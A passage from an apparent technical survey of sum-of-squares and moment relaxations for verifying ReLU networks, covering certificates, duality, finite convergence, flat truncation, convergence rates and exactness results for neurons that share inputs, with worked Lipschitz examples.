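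γ − f = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σₘgₘ + ψ₁h₁ + … + ψₗhₗ.

The multipliers σ₀, …, σₘ must be sums of squares so that σ₀ and each product σⱼgⱼ are nonnegative on K. The multipliers ψₖ can be any polynomials, because hₖ is zero on K. Every term on the right must have degree at most 2d, which limits the degree of each multiplier. The polynomials of the form σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σₘgₘ make up the quadratic module of the constraints, and the degree limit truncates it.

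The Motzkin polynomial has such a certificate on the unit disc. As Henrion shows, it equals

(x₁(1 − x₂²))² + (x₂(1 − x₁²))² + (x₁x₂)² + (1 − x₁² − x₂²),

so the constraint with a multiplier of 1 supplies what the squares alone cannot. For the problem of maximising x₁x₂ on the disc, the certificate is

½ − x₁x₂ = ½(x₁ − x₂)² + ½(1 − x₁² − x₂²).

The order-d sum-of-squares program minimises γ over all certificates of order d. The unknowns are γ, one Gram matrix for each σ and the coefficients of each ψ. Two polynomials are equal when all their coefficients agree, so the identity becomes a list of linear equations in these unknowns.

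Yang and colleagues write out this program for a binary network with three inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The seven variables satisfy five inequalities, one for each neuron and one for the input ball. At order one, σ₀ has an 8 × 8 Gram matrix and the other five multipliers are non-negative numbers. At order two, σ₀ has a 36 × 36 matrix and each of the other multipliers has an 8 × 8 matrix. The four equations that restrict hidden neurons to ±1 need no explicit multipliers, because replacing each squared neuron variable by 1 has the same effect.

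### Why the two sides fit together

At any point of K, the certificate's terms with σ are non-negative and its terms with ψ vanish, so f ≤ γ. The certificate therefore proves its bound regardless of how the solver found it. It does not have to be optimal. If a solver stops early with a feasible certificate and a margin bound of γ = −0.1, that certificate proves the property, even if a longer run would have reached −0.3. However, the identity must hold exactly, so rounding errors in a numerical solution need separate treatment.

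Applying a pseudo-average L to both sides of a certificate gives

γ − L(f) = L(σ₀) + L(σ₁g₁) + … + L(σₘgₘ) + L(ψ₁h₁) + … + L(ψₗhₗ).

The moment matrix makes L(σ₀) non-negative, the localizing matrices do the same for each L(σⱼgⱼ), and the remaining terms are zero. So L(f) ≤ γ for every feasible pseudo-average and every certificate of the same order. This inequality is weak duality, and its proof pairs each condition on the pseudo-average with a multiplier in the certificate.

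A feasible pseudo-average L in the moment program can have a value L(f) below f*, because true distributions that avoid the maximisers are also feasible. Only the program's optimal value is guaranteed to be an upper bound on f*, so a verifier that stops early should report a bound from the sum-of-squares side.

The two optimal values are often equal. They are equal whenever the moment program's objective is bounded over the feasible set and some feasible solution has matrices with only positive eigenvalues. In that case, some certificate also attains the optimal value. *Solving Stengle's Example in Rational Arithmetic* (2025) uses this argument for a one-variable problem. When an optimal pseudo-average and an optimal certificate have equal values, every term on the right of the last equation must be zero. Each squared polynomial in σ₀ then has pseudo-average zero, so one solution can be used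 to guess the other.

### The running example in four signs

We now apply both programs to the Lipschitz constant of f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), when distances between inputs are measured by the largest change in any coordinate (the sup norm). The previous section expressed it as the maximum of t₁(u₁ + u₂) + t₂(u₁ − u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the ReLU derivatives. Writing uᵢ = (1 + sᵢ)/2 turns the values 0 and 1 into signs, and the problem becomes

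maximise t₁ + C/2, where C = t₁s₁ + t₁s₂ + t₂s₁ − t₂s₂.

The equation uᵢ² = uᵢ becomes sᵢ² = 1. The encoding requires only tᵢ² ≤ 1, but the objective is linear in each tᵢ separately, so some maximiser has t₁ and t₂ both equal to ±1, and we can impose tᵢ² = 1. We can also omit x₁ and x₂, because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ take every combination of signs on the box, so all four choices of s₁ and s₂ occur.

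This leaves 16 sign combinations. Grouping the terms gives C = s₁(t₁ + t₂) + s₂(t₁ − t₂). One of the two brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so C is always 2 or −2. The objective is therefore at most 1 + 1 = 2, and four of the 16 combinations attain this value.

A common shortcut multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. If each input changes by at most ε, each ReLU input changes by at most 2ε, and the sum of the two outputs by at most 4ε. The shortcut therefore gives a bound of 4, twice the true value. Chen and colleagues call such products extremely loose in general, because they combine the layers' worst cases as if all of them could occur at once.

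### Order one: 1 + √2

The first-order moment matrix has five rows, for 1, t₁, t₂, s₁ and s₂. All diagonal entries equal 1, because each variable has square 1. As in the first section, we can represent the entries as inner products of vectors. We take the same vector for t₁ as for the constant 1, a perpendicular unit vector for t₂, and

s₁ = (t₁ + t₂)/√2, s₂ = (t₁ − t₂)/√2.

These equations are between vectors, and no choice of signs (±1) satisfies them, because the right-hand sides would then be 0 or ±√2. With r = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, the equations give the following moment matrix.

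| | 1 | t₁ | t₂ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | r | r |
| **t₁** | 1 | 1 | 0 | r | r |
| **t₂** | 0 | 0 | 1 | r | −r |
| **s₁** | r | r | r | 1 | 0 |
| **s₂** | r | r | −r | 0 | 1 |

The matrix is positive semidefinite because its entries are inner products. It gives L(t₁) = 1 and L(C) = 4r = 2√2, so the objective is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414.

The previous section showed with vectors that no first-order solution exceeds this value. A certificate proves the same bound by algebra. Its squares must have pseudo-average zero here, and the vector equations suggest which ones to use. Whenever all four variables are ±1,

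1 + √2 − t₁ − C/2 = ½(1 − t₁)² + (1/(2√2))·[(s₁ − (t₁ + t₂)/√2)² + (s₂ − (t₁ − t₂)/√2)²].

The square (1 − t₁)² equals 2 − 2t₁, so the first term on the right is 1 − t₁. The expression in square brackets expands to s₁² + s₂² + t₁² + t₂² − √2·C, which is 4 − √2·C. Dividing by 2√2 gives √2 − C/2, and the identity follows.

The excess comes from averaging over points that violate the constraints, as with the first-order solution in the first section. The matrix in the table is the average of the products at (t₁, t₂, s₁, s₂) = (1, 1, √2, 0) and at (1, −1, 0, √2). The constraints require s₁² to be 1, but it is 2 at the first point and 0 at the second.

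### Order two: the exact value

At order two, the equation s₁² = 1 must also hold on average after we multiply it by any monomial of degree at most two. One of these new conditions is L(t₁t₂(s₁² − 1)) = 0. At both points above, t₁t₂(s₁² − 1) equals 1, so its average over their mixture is also 1 and the mixture is no longer feasible.

In fact, no second-order pseudo-average can contain the matrix in the table. The reason is the square of C,

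C² = s₁²(t₁ + t₂)² + s₂²(t₁ − t₂)² + 2s₁s₂(t₁² − t₂²).

When all squares equal 1, the first two terms add up to 2t₁² + 2t₂² = 4, and the last term vanishes. The second-order conditions include every substitution in this calculation, so they force L(C²) = 4. The moment matrix condition also implies L(C²) ≥ L(C)², because the square of C − L(C) cannot have a negative pseudo-average, so L(C) ≤ 2. The first-order solution has L(C) = 2√2, which would require L(C²) to be at least 8. The first-order program allows this solution because L(C²) does not appear in it.

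Since L(t₁) is at most 1, the second-order bound is at most 1 + 2/2 = 2, which is the true value. The corresponding certificate is short:

2 − t₁ − C/2 = ½(1 − t₁)² + ⅛(2 − C)².

The first square again gives 1 − t₁. The second expands to 4 − 4C + C² = 8 − 4C, and one eighth of this is 1 − C/2. Both squares vanish when t₁ = 1 and C = 2, which holds exactly at the four maximisers.

This short form is valid for signs. To check it as a certificate for the original constraints, with tᵢ² ≤ 1 and sᵢ² = 1, we write out all the multipliers:

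2 − t₁ − C/2 = ½(1 − t₁)² + ⅛(2 − C)²
+ [½ + ⅛(s₁ + s₂)²](1 − t₁²) + ⅛(s₁ − s₂)²(1 − t₂²)
+ ¼(1 + t₁t₂)(1 − s₁²) + ¼(1 − t₁t₂)(1 − s₂²).

This identity holds for all real numbers. The multipliers of the inequalities 1 − t₁² ≥ 0 and 1 − t₂² ≥ 0 are sums of squares, as the rules require. The multipliers in the last line can be negative, for example when t₁ = 2 and t₂ = −2, which is allowed because they multiply equations. All terms have degree at most four, the limit at order two. The bound of 2 therefore holds without restricting t₁ and t₂ to ±1.

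As the previous section showed, a Lipschitz constant of 2 implies that f ≤ 2 on the whole box. The certificate therefore also proves that f(x) < 2.2, which the first-order bound left undecided.

The improvement requires a larger matrix. With four variables, there are 5 monomials of degree at most one and 15 of degree at most two, so the moment matrix grows from 5 to 15 rows. We can use the equations to delete the rows for t₁², t₂², s₁² and s₂², because each repeats the row for 1. This leaves 11 rows, for the constant, the four variables and their six pairwise products. The number of different moments falls from 70 to 16, including L(1) = 1.

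### Putinar's, Schmüdgen's and Krivine's certificates

The certificates so far have the form used in a theorem by Mihai Putinar, with a separate sum-of-squares multiplier for each inequality. Under a condition slightly stronger than boundedness of K, the theorem guarantees that every polynomial that is strictly positive on K has such a certificate at some order. With m inequalities, the semidefinite program at each order has m + 1 Gram matrices.

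Konrad Schmüdgen's theorem also allows multipliers for products of different inequalities, such as g₁g₂ or g₁g₂g₃. It requires only that K is closed and bounded, as *Solving Stengle's Example in Rational Arithmetic* notes. The search is still a semidefinite program, but m inequalities have 2ᵐ products, counting the empty one, so the number of Gram matrices can grow exponentially. With a single inequality, the two types of certificate are the same.

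The running example shows how such products arise. Suppose we require only sᵢ² ≤ 1, which corresponds to allowing any derivative between 0 and 1. The multiplier ¼(1 + t₁t₂) then belongs to an inequality, but it is not a sum of squares. We can rewrite it as

¼(1 + t₁t₂) = ⅛(t₁ + t₂)² + ⅛(1 − t₁²) + ⅛(1 − t₂²).

Multiplying this by 1 − s₁² produces terms such as ⅛(1 − t₁²)(1 − s₁²), a product of two constraints with a positive coefficient. The multiplier ¼(1 − t₁t₂) can be expanded the same way. The result is a Schmüdgen certificate, still of degree four, that proves the bound of 2 under the weaker constraints.

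A theorem that goes back to Jean-Louis Krivine leads to certificates without squares. We first scale the inequalities so that every gⱼ lies between 0 and 1 on K. In a certificate, γ − f is then a sum of products of the factors gⱼ and 1 − gⱼ, each with a non-negative coefficient. The only unknowns are these coefficients and γ, so for a fixed degree the search is a linear program. Latorre and colleagues used a hierarchy of this type for their Lipschitz bounds.

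On the running example, Krivine's method does surprisingly well. With all four variables between −1 and 1, the factors are (1 + t₁)/2, (1 − t₁)/2 and the corresponding expressions for the other variables. Products of just two factors already give the exact value:

2 − t₁ − C/2 = ½[(1 − t₁)(1 + s₁) + (1 − t₁)(1 + s₂) + (1 + t₂)(1 − s₁) + (1 − t₂)(1 − s₂)].

This certificate has degree two. The first-order semidefinite program also has degree two but gives only 2.414, because it does not contain products of the linear bounds. If we added these four products to it as constraints, its value would also be 2.

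That success depends on where the maximum lies. Suppose we maximise 1 − x² for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, using the factors (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. The maximum is 1, so an exact certificate must write x² as a sum of products of these factors with non-negative coefficients. This is impossible because at x = 0, x² is zero but every such product is positive. The bounds from the linear programs therefore approach 1 but never reach it. A semidefinite program gives the exact maximum at order one because x² is a square. Chen and colleagues state more broadly that the linear hierarchy cannot converge in finitely many steps on continuous problems. The obstruction arises when some maximiser makes none of the factors zero. In the running example, every maximiser over the box makes some factors zero, so a finite degree can be exact.

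## When a finite order gives the exact value

In the running example, the hierarchy reached the true Lipschitz constant at order two, but the basic theorem guarantees only that the bounds approach the true maximum f* as the order increases. Guaranteeing that a bound equals f* at some finite order requires further conditions, and the usual ones fail for ReLU networks.

### Convergence for bounded problems

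The convergence theorem assumes that the constraints are Archimedean, meaning that for some number R, the polynomial R² − x₁² − … − xₙ² has a certificate of the kind defined in the previous section. This certificate proves that the set K is bounded, in the algebraic form that the hierarchy uses.

Putinar's theorem requires this condition. If γ is any number above f*, then γ − f is strictly positive on K, so it has a certificate of some order, and from that order onwards the bound is at most γ. Since γ can be as close to f* as we like, the bounds converge to f*. *On the complexity of Putinar's Positivstellensatz* (2008) credits Lasserre as the first to read Putinar's theorem this way.

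If the largest margin is negative, we can choose γ between it and zero, and the theorem guarantees that some finite order proves the margin never exceeds γ. The hierarchy therefore eventually proves every property whose largest margin is negative, even if its bounds never equal f*. The theorem does not give the order needed.

ReLU networks on a box always satisfy the Archimedean condition. The quadratic box constraints bound the squares of the inputs directly. For a hidden neuron, the identity

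v² − z² = (v − z)² − 2z(z − v)

holds for all real v and z. The last term vanishes by the ReLU equation, so this is a certificate that z² ≤ v². The number v is an affine function of variables in the previous layer, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its square in terms of theirs. The difference between the two sides of that inequality is a nonnegative quadratic polynomial and hence a sum of squares. Repeating the step for each layer bounds every variable in the network.

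If the box has linear constraints x − l ≥ 0 and u − x ≥ 0 instead, the quadratic constraint follows from

(u − x)(x − l) = [(u − x)²(x − l) + (x − l)²(u − x)]/(u − l).

The terms on the right have degree three, so this certificate is available only from order two.

The order needed for exactness depends on both the set K and the constraints used to describe it. Henrion and Safey El Din (2026), in *Convergence rate of the moment-SOS hierarchy for univariate polynomial optimization*, minimise x³ − x over two intervals, [−1, 0] and [1, 2], described by x + 1 ≥ 0, x(x − 1) ≥ 0 and 2 − x ≥ 0. The true minimum is 0, and the lower bounds at orders two, three and four are about −0.343, −0.125 and 0. If the second interval is [1, N], the order needed grows without limit as N increases. But if the single constraint (x + 1)x(x − 1)(N − x) ≥ 0 describes the same set, order three is exact for every N.

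### Generic problems and ReLU constraints

Nie (2012), in *Optimality Conditions and Finite Convergence of Lasserre's Hierarchy*, proved that an Archimedean problem reaches its exact value at a finite order if three standard conditions from nonlinear optimisation hold at every global optimum. *Convergence rates for the moment-SoS hierarchy* (2024) writes them out in terms of Lagrange multipliers:

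- Constraint qualification: the gradients of all active constraints are linearly independent. Equations are always active, and an inequality is active if it holds with equality.
- Strict complementarity: every active inequality has a positive multiplier, so relaxing it slightly would improve the optimum.
- Second-order sufficiency: the objective, corrected by the multipliers, gets strictly worse to second order in every direction that the active constraints leave open.

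Nie also showed that these conditions hold generically. They can fail only if the problem's coefficients satisfy certain polynomial equations, and coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy them with probability zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore write that the hierarchy can solve almost all polynomial optimisation problems exactly.

However, "almost all" refers to problems whose coefficients can all vary freely, and most coefficients of a ReLU encoding are fixed. Training changes the weights inside v, but the right-hand side of z(z − v) = 0 must stay zero for the equation to describe a ReLU. The whole family of network problems can therefore lie inside the exceptional set.

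Nie's theorem never applies to a problem that contains a ReLU in the standard encoding, z(z − v) = 0 with z − v ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0, because the gradients of the active constraints are linearly dependent at every feasible point. The gradient of z(z − v) with respect to (v, z) is (−z, 2z − v). On the active branch, where z = v > 0, this equals z times (−1, 1), which is a multiple of the gradient of the active constraint z − v ≥ 0. On the inactive branch, where z = 0 and v < 0, it is a multiple of (0, 1), the gradient of the active constraint z ≥ 0. At the kink, where v = z = 0, it is zero.

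The Lipschitz encoding has a different problem, in that whole regions of inputs are usually optimal, whereas second-order sufficiency requires isolated optima. This happens because the objective does not contain the input x, and all inputs with the same pattern of active neurons share the same derivatives. In the running example, we removed x, which left a smaller problem in four signs. That problem has isolated maximisers and satisfies all three conditions.

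These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a problem that violates them may still reach its exact value. But finite convergence can also fail completely. Consider maximising x subject to (1 − x)³(1 + x) ≥ 0. The feasible set is the interval [−1, 1], so the maximum is 1. An exact certificate would have the form

1 − x = σ₀ + σ₁(1 − x)³(1 + x).

At x = 1 the left side and the last term are zero, so σ₀ is zero too. A sum of squares that vanishes at a point also has derivative zero there, and so does the last term. The derivative of the right side at x = 1 is therefore 0, but that of the left side is −1. Henrion and Safey El Din use this argument to show that no order gives an exact certificate. At order two, the identity

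5/4 − x = (x² − x − ½)² + (1 − x)³(1 + x)

proves a bound of 1.25. For a degree-four problem of this kind, they find that the error at order d is exactly 1/(2d(d − 1)), which is ¼ at order two and 1/12 at order three. The cause is that the gradient of the constraint vanishes at the maximiser, as the gradient of the ReLU equation does at its kink.

### Detecting exactness with flat truncation

These theorems do not give the order in advance, so we need a way to recognise an exact bound after solving the program. The usual test is flat truncation, which compares the ranks of moment matrices Mₛ contained in the optimal moment matrix of order d. The rows of Mₛ are indexed by the monomials of degree at most s. For a quadratic problem, flat truncation holds if Mₛ and Mₛ₋₁ have the same rank r for some s from 1 to d. For a problem of higher degree, s − 1 is replaced by s − d₀, where d₀ is the lowest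 possible relaxation order.

If the ranks are equal, the numbers in Mₛ are the moments of a probability distribution on r points of K. The average of f over these points is at most f*, but it is also the optimal value of the relaxation, which is at least f*. The relaxation's value is therefore exactly f*, and each of the r points is a maximiser.

If r = 1, the first moments L(x₁), …, L(xₙ) are the coordinates of the maximiser. If r is larger, an eigenvalue computation separates the r points. In a verification problem, the input coordinates of each point form a worst-case input. If its margin is positive, this input is a counterexample, and running the network on it confirms this without relying on the semidefinite program.

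At order one, M₀ is the single number 1, so flat truncation reduces to the rank-one criterion for Shor's relaxation. The first-order matrix of the running example had rank two and failed the test. At order two, the problem in four signs has the maximisers

(t₁, t₂, s₁, s₂) = (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, 1).

Averaging over these four points gives matrices M₁ and M₂ that both have rank four. No optimal solution has a higher rank, and interior-point solvers tend to return a solution of the highest possible rank, so the ranks of their output would show that the relaxation is exact here. The point (1, 1, 1, −1), for instance, describes the region where only the first neuron is active. There f(x) = x₁ + x₂, so raising both inputs by the same amount raises f by twice that amount.

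Zhang and colleagues give an example from training, in which they learn four activation coefficients of a network with two hidden layers. The test fails at order one and succeeds at order two, where the solution recovers the coefficients 1, −2, 1 and −1 exactly.

The bound can be exact even when the flatness test fails. If infinitely many inputs attain the maximum, the high-rank solutions that some solvers return will usually fail the test. Solvers also compute eigenvalues with rounding errors, so the user has to decide which eigenvalues count as zero.

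### How fast the bounds converge

If the exact value is out of reach, it matters how quickly the error shrinks as d grows. The best current rates for the dense hierarchy, which exploits no sparsity, apply to simple sets. *Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations* (2026) proves that the error on the hypercube [−1, 1]ⁿ is at most of order 1/d⁴ and extends this rate to every Archimedean description whose active constraints have linearly independent gradients. These include the standard descriptions of the ball, the sphere and the simplex.

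This is a large improvement on earlier results. Baldi and Slot (2023), in *Degree bounds for Putinar's Positivstellensatz on the hypercube*, proved a rate of 1/d and showed that the error for some polynomials shrinks no faster than 1/d⁸. In September 2026, Henrion and Safey El Din still listed log³(d)/d² as the best upper bound on the error for the hypercube. They also proved that the error for problems in one variable is at most of order 1/d² for any description of a bounded set, and their example above shows that this rate cannot be improved.

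For general sets the guarantees are weaker. The bound from 2008 guaranteed an error below ε only at an order exponential in a power of 1/ε. *On the Effective Putinar's Positivstellensatz and Moment Approximation* (Baldi and Mourrain, 2021) replaced this with a polynomial in 1/ε, and *On Łojasiewicz Inequalities and the Effective Putinar's Positivstellensatz* (2022) removed the number of variables from the exponent. A polynomial bound for Schmüdgen's certificates had been known since 2004, according to *The Effective Lasserre's Perturbative Positivstellensatz* (2026).

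That exponent still depends on the Łojasiewicz exponent, which compares a point's distance from K with how much it violates the constraints. If the violation grows in proportion to the distance, the Łojasiewicz exponent is 1. Baldi and Mourrain show that this happens whenever the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent. For a ReLU, the point v = 0, z = √δ violates the equation z(z − v) = 0 by only δ, but its distance from the graph is √(δ/2). The violation shrinks like the square of the distance, so the Łojasiewicz exponent is at least 2. The 1/d⁴ rate does not cover the standard ReLU encoding, because the gradients are linearly dependent.

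Even where the rates apply, they describe large orders and contain constants that can grow with the number of variables. They give little information about orders one and two, which are usually the only ones feasible to compute for a network.

### Binary variables guarantee exactness at an exponential cost

Adding a binary variable u for each undecided neuron gives a guarantee that does not depend on gradients. This u is the ReLU derivative from the Lipschitz encoding, with the same constraints u² = u and (u − ½)v ≥ 0. The neuron's output is now z = uv. Once every u is fixed, the network is linear and verification becomes a linear program.

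We can turn this into a certificate. With k undecided neurons, there are 2ᵏ patterns of zeros and ones. For each pattern a, let δₐ be the product of k factors, where the i-th factor is uᵢ if aᵢ = 1 and 1 − uᵢ if aᵢ = 0. This product equals 1 at its own pattern and 0 at the others, so the squares of the 2ᵏ products add up to 1. For each pattern, linear programming duality lets us write γ − f as a combination of the constraints with non-negative constant multipliers. This also works for patterns that no input produces, because the box is bounded. Multiplying each expression by its δₐ² and adding the results gives a certificate for γ − f on the whole problem. The squares have degree 2k and the constraints have degree at most two, so the total degree is at most 2k + 2.

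The hierarchy is therefore exact by order k + 1 for a ReLU network of any depth. The argument extends Monique Laurent's 2003 theorem, which guarantees exactness at order n + 1 for linear constraints on n variables that are all 0 or 1. If the only constraints are the equations that make the variables binary, order n suffices. The order needed can be much lower. For the four signs in the running example, exactness is guaranteed at order four, but order two was already exact.

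At order k + 1, the moment matrix has a row for every product of distinct binary variables, so it has at least 2ᵏ rows, or more than a million for k = 20 undecided neurons. Solving one small linear program for each of the 2ᵏ patterns gives the same answer with far less computation, so the theorem does not give a practical method.

### No fixed order works for every network

A fixed order d avoids this exponential growth, because the number of rows is then at most polynomial in the number of variables. Interior-point methods then solve the program to a given accuracy in polynomial time. But verification is NP-hard, so if a fixed order were exact for all ReLU networks, P would equal NP.

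This argument already holds for networks with one hidden layer. Since ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = |s|, such a network can compute the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges of a graph, with one input per node and two neurons per edge. The sum is convex, so its maximum over the box [−1, 1]ⁿ occurs at a corner, where every input is 1 or −1. The inputs then divide the nodes into two groups, and each edge between the groups contributes 2, so the maximum is twice the size of the graph's largest cut. Computing that size is NP-hard. Since cut sizes are integers, any upper bound less than 2 above the maximum would determine it.

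Thus, unless P = NP, every fixed order has a positive error on some one-layer networks. This worst-case result gives no estimate of the error and does not rule out exactness for networks with special structure.

### Exactness for single neurons

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) look for such structure in one-layer networks. They study the first-order relaxation DeepSDP. They begin with a single neuron z = ReLU(x + b) whose input x is a number in an interval, and prove that the relaxation is exact if the midpoint of the interval plus the bias b is at least zero.

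Some condition of this kind is necessary. Take −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and b = −¾, so that the true maximum of z is ¼. In the vector description of the first-order relaxation, the input is a vector p of length at most 1, and the largest value for the output is

½(e·p − ¾ + |p − ¾e|).

If p has length 1 and e·p = ⅔, then p − ¾e has length ¾, and the expression equals ⅓. No other p gives a larger value, so the first-order bound is ⅓.

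Order two removes this error for every bias. Suppose v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and define a = z/u and c = (z − v)/|l|. Both are non-negative, the ReLU equation says that ac = 0, and v = ua − |l|c. The slanted edge of the triangle relaxation becomes a + c ≤ 1. Whenever ac = 0,

1 − a − c = (1 − a − c)² + a²(1 − v/u) + c²(1 + v/|l|) + a(1 − a)² + c(1 − c)².

The term a²(1 − v/u) reduces to a²(1 − a), because the remaining part contains ac. Adding a(1 − a)² gives a(1 − a). Similarly, the two terms with c add up to c(1 − c), and expanding the first square then proves the identity.

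Every term on the right is a square or a square times a valid constraint, and no term has degree above three, so this is a certificate of order two. The second-order relaxation is therefore at least as tight as the triangle relaxation of each neuron, if the interval bounds on v are among the constraints or follow from the box. In the example with b = −¾, the second-order bound thus equals the true value, ¼.

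The 2025 paper also covers a layer of several neurons with a diagonal weight matrix and inputs restricted to a box. Each neuron then has its own input, so the problem splits into independent single-neuron problems, and the relaxation is exact under the same condition on the midpoints and biases.

The first-order relaxation is not always exact for ellipsoidal input sets, although Azuma, Kim and Yamashita state that it is. One counterexample has the unit disc as its input set and three neurons without biases, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point in directions 120° apart. The weight vectors add up to zero, so the sum of the outputs is half the sum of |wᵢ·x|, and its maximum is 1. In the relaxation, we can represent the two inputs by perpendicular vectors of length 1/√2. The vector for each neuron's input then also has length 1/√2, and the sum of the outputs can reach 3/(2√2), about 1.061.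 The first-order bound for the two neurons of the running example was exact on the same disc, so exactness does not depend only on the shape of the input set.

### Pairs of neurons that share inputs

In their 2026 paper, Azuma and colleagues allow limited input sharing. They first replace all determined neurons by linear expressions, then draw an input-sharing graph whose nodes are the undecided neurons. An edge joins two neurons if at least one input has a nonzero weight in both, so a diagonal weight matrix gives a graph without edges. The new result concerns graphs that are matchings, in which every node has at most one edge, so each undecided neuron is either isolated or paired with one other.

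Each pair must also be what the paper calls a regular rank-one edge. This means that the shared inputs must affect both neurons through a single number t, so the two neurons' weights on those inputs must be proportional. Each neuron must also have private inputs that can make v either negative or positive for every value of t.

After rescaling t to the interval from −1 to 1, the inputs to the two neurons are

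v₁ = p₁ + α₁t and v₂ = p₂ + α₂t,

where p₁ and p₂ depend only on private inputs and biases and vary independently. The proof describes the convex hull of all values that t, v₁, z₁, v₂ and z₂ can take together. For a fixed t, each neuron's hull is the usual triangle, with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The limits l and u are linear in t, and the regularity condition keeps l negative and u positive throughout.

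A point on either neuron's graph at some t is therefore a mixture of a point in its triangle at t = −1, with weight (1 − t)/2, and a point in its triangle at t = 1, with weight (1 + t)/2. Because the weights are the same for both neurons, we can mix the two neurons' points together. The hull of the pair thus consists of all mixtures of the two triangles at t = −1 with the two triangles at t = 1, which are exactly the points that lie in both single-neuron hulls with the same t.

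This removes the interaction between the neurons. Farkas' lemma describes all linear inequalities that follow from a given set, and it implies that any valid linear inequality for the pair is a sum of valid inequalities for the individual neurons. If each of these has a certificate of order two, the pair has one too. The blocks, which are pairs and isolated neurons, share no variables, so their maxima and certificates add up. The sum of the certificates is an order-two certificate for the whole layer that never multiplies variables from different blocks. The dense relaxation allows all the same certificates, so it is also exact.

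The theorem also restricts the objective. Replacing determined neurons with linear expressions can add input terms to it, and within a pair these terms must depend on the inputs only through p₁, p₂ and t.

One step of the proof is open to question because it uses order-two certificates, attributed to the earlier work, for every valid linear inequality of a neuron with two inputs, t and p. But the April 2025 version of that work proves exactness only for a neuron with one input and under the condition on its bias. The identity for 1 − a − c removes the bias condition but does not cover all inequalities that involve t separately.

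### A worked example with four neurons

The appendix of the 2026 paper works through a network with four inputs between −1 and 1 and four neurons,

v₁ = ½x₁ + x₂, v₂ = −½x₁ + x₃, v₃ = x₄, v₄ = x₂ + 2,

and maximises z₁ + 2z₂ − z₃ + z₄. The fourth neuron is determined, because v₄ lies between 1 and 3, so z₄ = x₂ + 2. The other three are undecided. The first two share x₁, and the third shares nothing, so the graph is a matching with one edge.

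The edge is regular. The shared number t = x₁ changes v₁ and v₂ by at most ½ in either direction. The private inputs x₂ and x₃ range from −1 to 1, so each neuron can still take both signs when t is fixed.

The objective is now 2 − z₃ + (x₂ + z₁ + 2z₂). The isolated neuron contributes at most 0. For the pair, increasing x₂ or x₃ never lowers the expression in brackets, so we set both to 1 and get

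1 + (1 + ½x₁) + 2(1 − ½x₁) = 4 − ½x₁.

This is largest at x₁ = −1, where it equals 9/2. The maximum for the network is therefore 2 + 9/2 = 13/2, and the input (−1, 1, 1, −1) attains it with outputs z = (½, 3/2, 0, 3).

The first-order relaxation is not exact here. With quadratic box constraints, suitable vectors for x₁, x₂ and x₃ give the pair a value of at least 4.508, so the bound for the whole network is at least 6.508, above the exact value of 6.5. For order two, Azuma and colleagues computed a certificate for the pair with the solver MOSEK. The coefficients on the two sides of its identity differ by at most 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, which is numerical evidence of exactness but not an algebraic proof.

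The hull description gives the same answer without a semidefinite program. A linear objective reaches its maximum over the hull at t = −1 or t = 1, with each neuron at one of the three corners of its triangle, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 points to compare for each pair. In this example, the best value is 9/2 at t = −1 and 7/2 at t = 1. The theorem shows that order two is strong enough for these cases, but a small linear program already solves them, so the theorem makes no new class of networks easy to verify.

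### How restrictive the conditions are

Trained, fully connected layers almost never satisfy these conditions, because every neuron normally has a nonzero weight on every input. Three or more undecided neurons are then all joined to one another, so the graph is not a matching. With exactly two, the graph is a single edge, but neither neuron has private inputs. Fixing the shared inputs also fixes v, so v cannot take both signs and the edge is not regular. Azuma and colleagues remark that without private inputs, regularity requires the shared part itself to cross zero, but in that case no values can satisfy their inequality. The theorem therefore covers such a layer only if at most one neuron is undecided.

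The running example lies outside the theorem for the same reason, since both of its neurons take exactly x₁ and x₂ as inputs. It also violates the rank condition, because the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are not proportional.

Layers with sparse connections, such as convolutional layers, have a better chance of meeting these strict requirements. But neurons with overlapping patches of an image usually share several pixels, and their trained weights on those pixels are practically never proportional. The private inputs must also vary v by more than the shared inputs do. In practice, the undecided neurons would have to be few and far apart. Azuma and colleagues leave open whether order two remains exact when one neuron shares inputs with several others, when the graph contains cycles, or when two neurons share inputs in more than one independent direction.

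## Problem size and numerical reliability

Even where the order-two relaxation is exact in theory, the semidefinite program may be too large to solve, or rounding errors may make the solver's answer an invalid bound.

### Counting rows and moments

The order-d moment matrix in n variables has C(n+d, d) rows, one for each monomial of degree at most d. Each monomial has n non-negative integer exponents that add up to at most d. If we add a spare exponent for the unused degree, the n + 1 exponents add up to exactly d. We can draw them as a line of d dots, with n dividers splitting the dots into n + 1 groups whose sizes are the exponents. There are C(n+d, d) such lines, because we choose which d of the n + d positions hold dots.

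Multiplying pairs of these monomials gives exactly the monomials of degree at most 2d, so the matrix contains C(n+2d, 2d) different moments, including L(1) = 1. For fixed d and large n, the number of rows grows like nᵈ/d! and the number of moments like n²ᵈ/(2d)!.

| Variables n | Rows, order 1 | Rows, order 2 | Rows, order 3 | Moments, order 2 | Newton matrix, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 70 | 39 kB |
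| 10 | 11 | 66 | 286 | 1,001 | 8 MB |
| 20 | 21 | 231 | 1,771 | 10,626 | 0.9 GB |
| 50 | 51 | 1,326 | 23,426 | 316,251 | 0.8 TB |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 176,851 | 4,598,126 | 169 TB |
| 1,284 | 1,285 | 826,255 | 354,463,395 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 10²³ bytes |

The last row describes a small MNIST network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons. At order two, its moment matrix alone takes up 5.5 terabytes.

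### Memory and time

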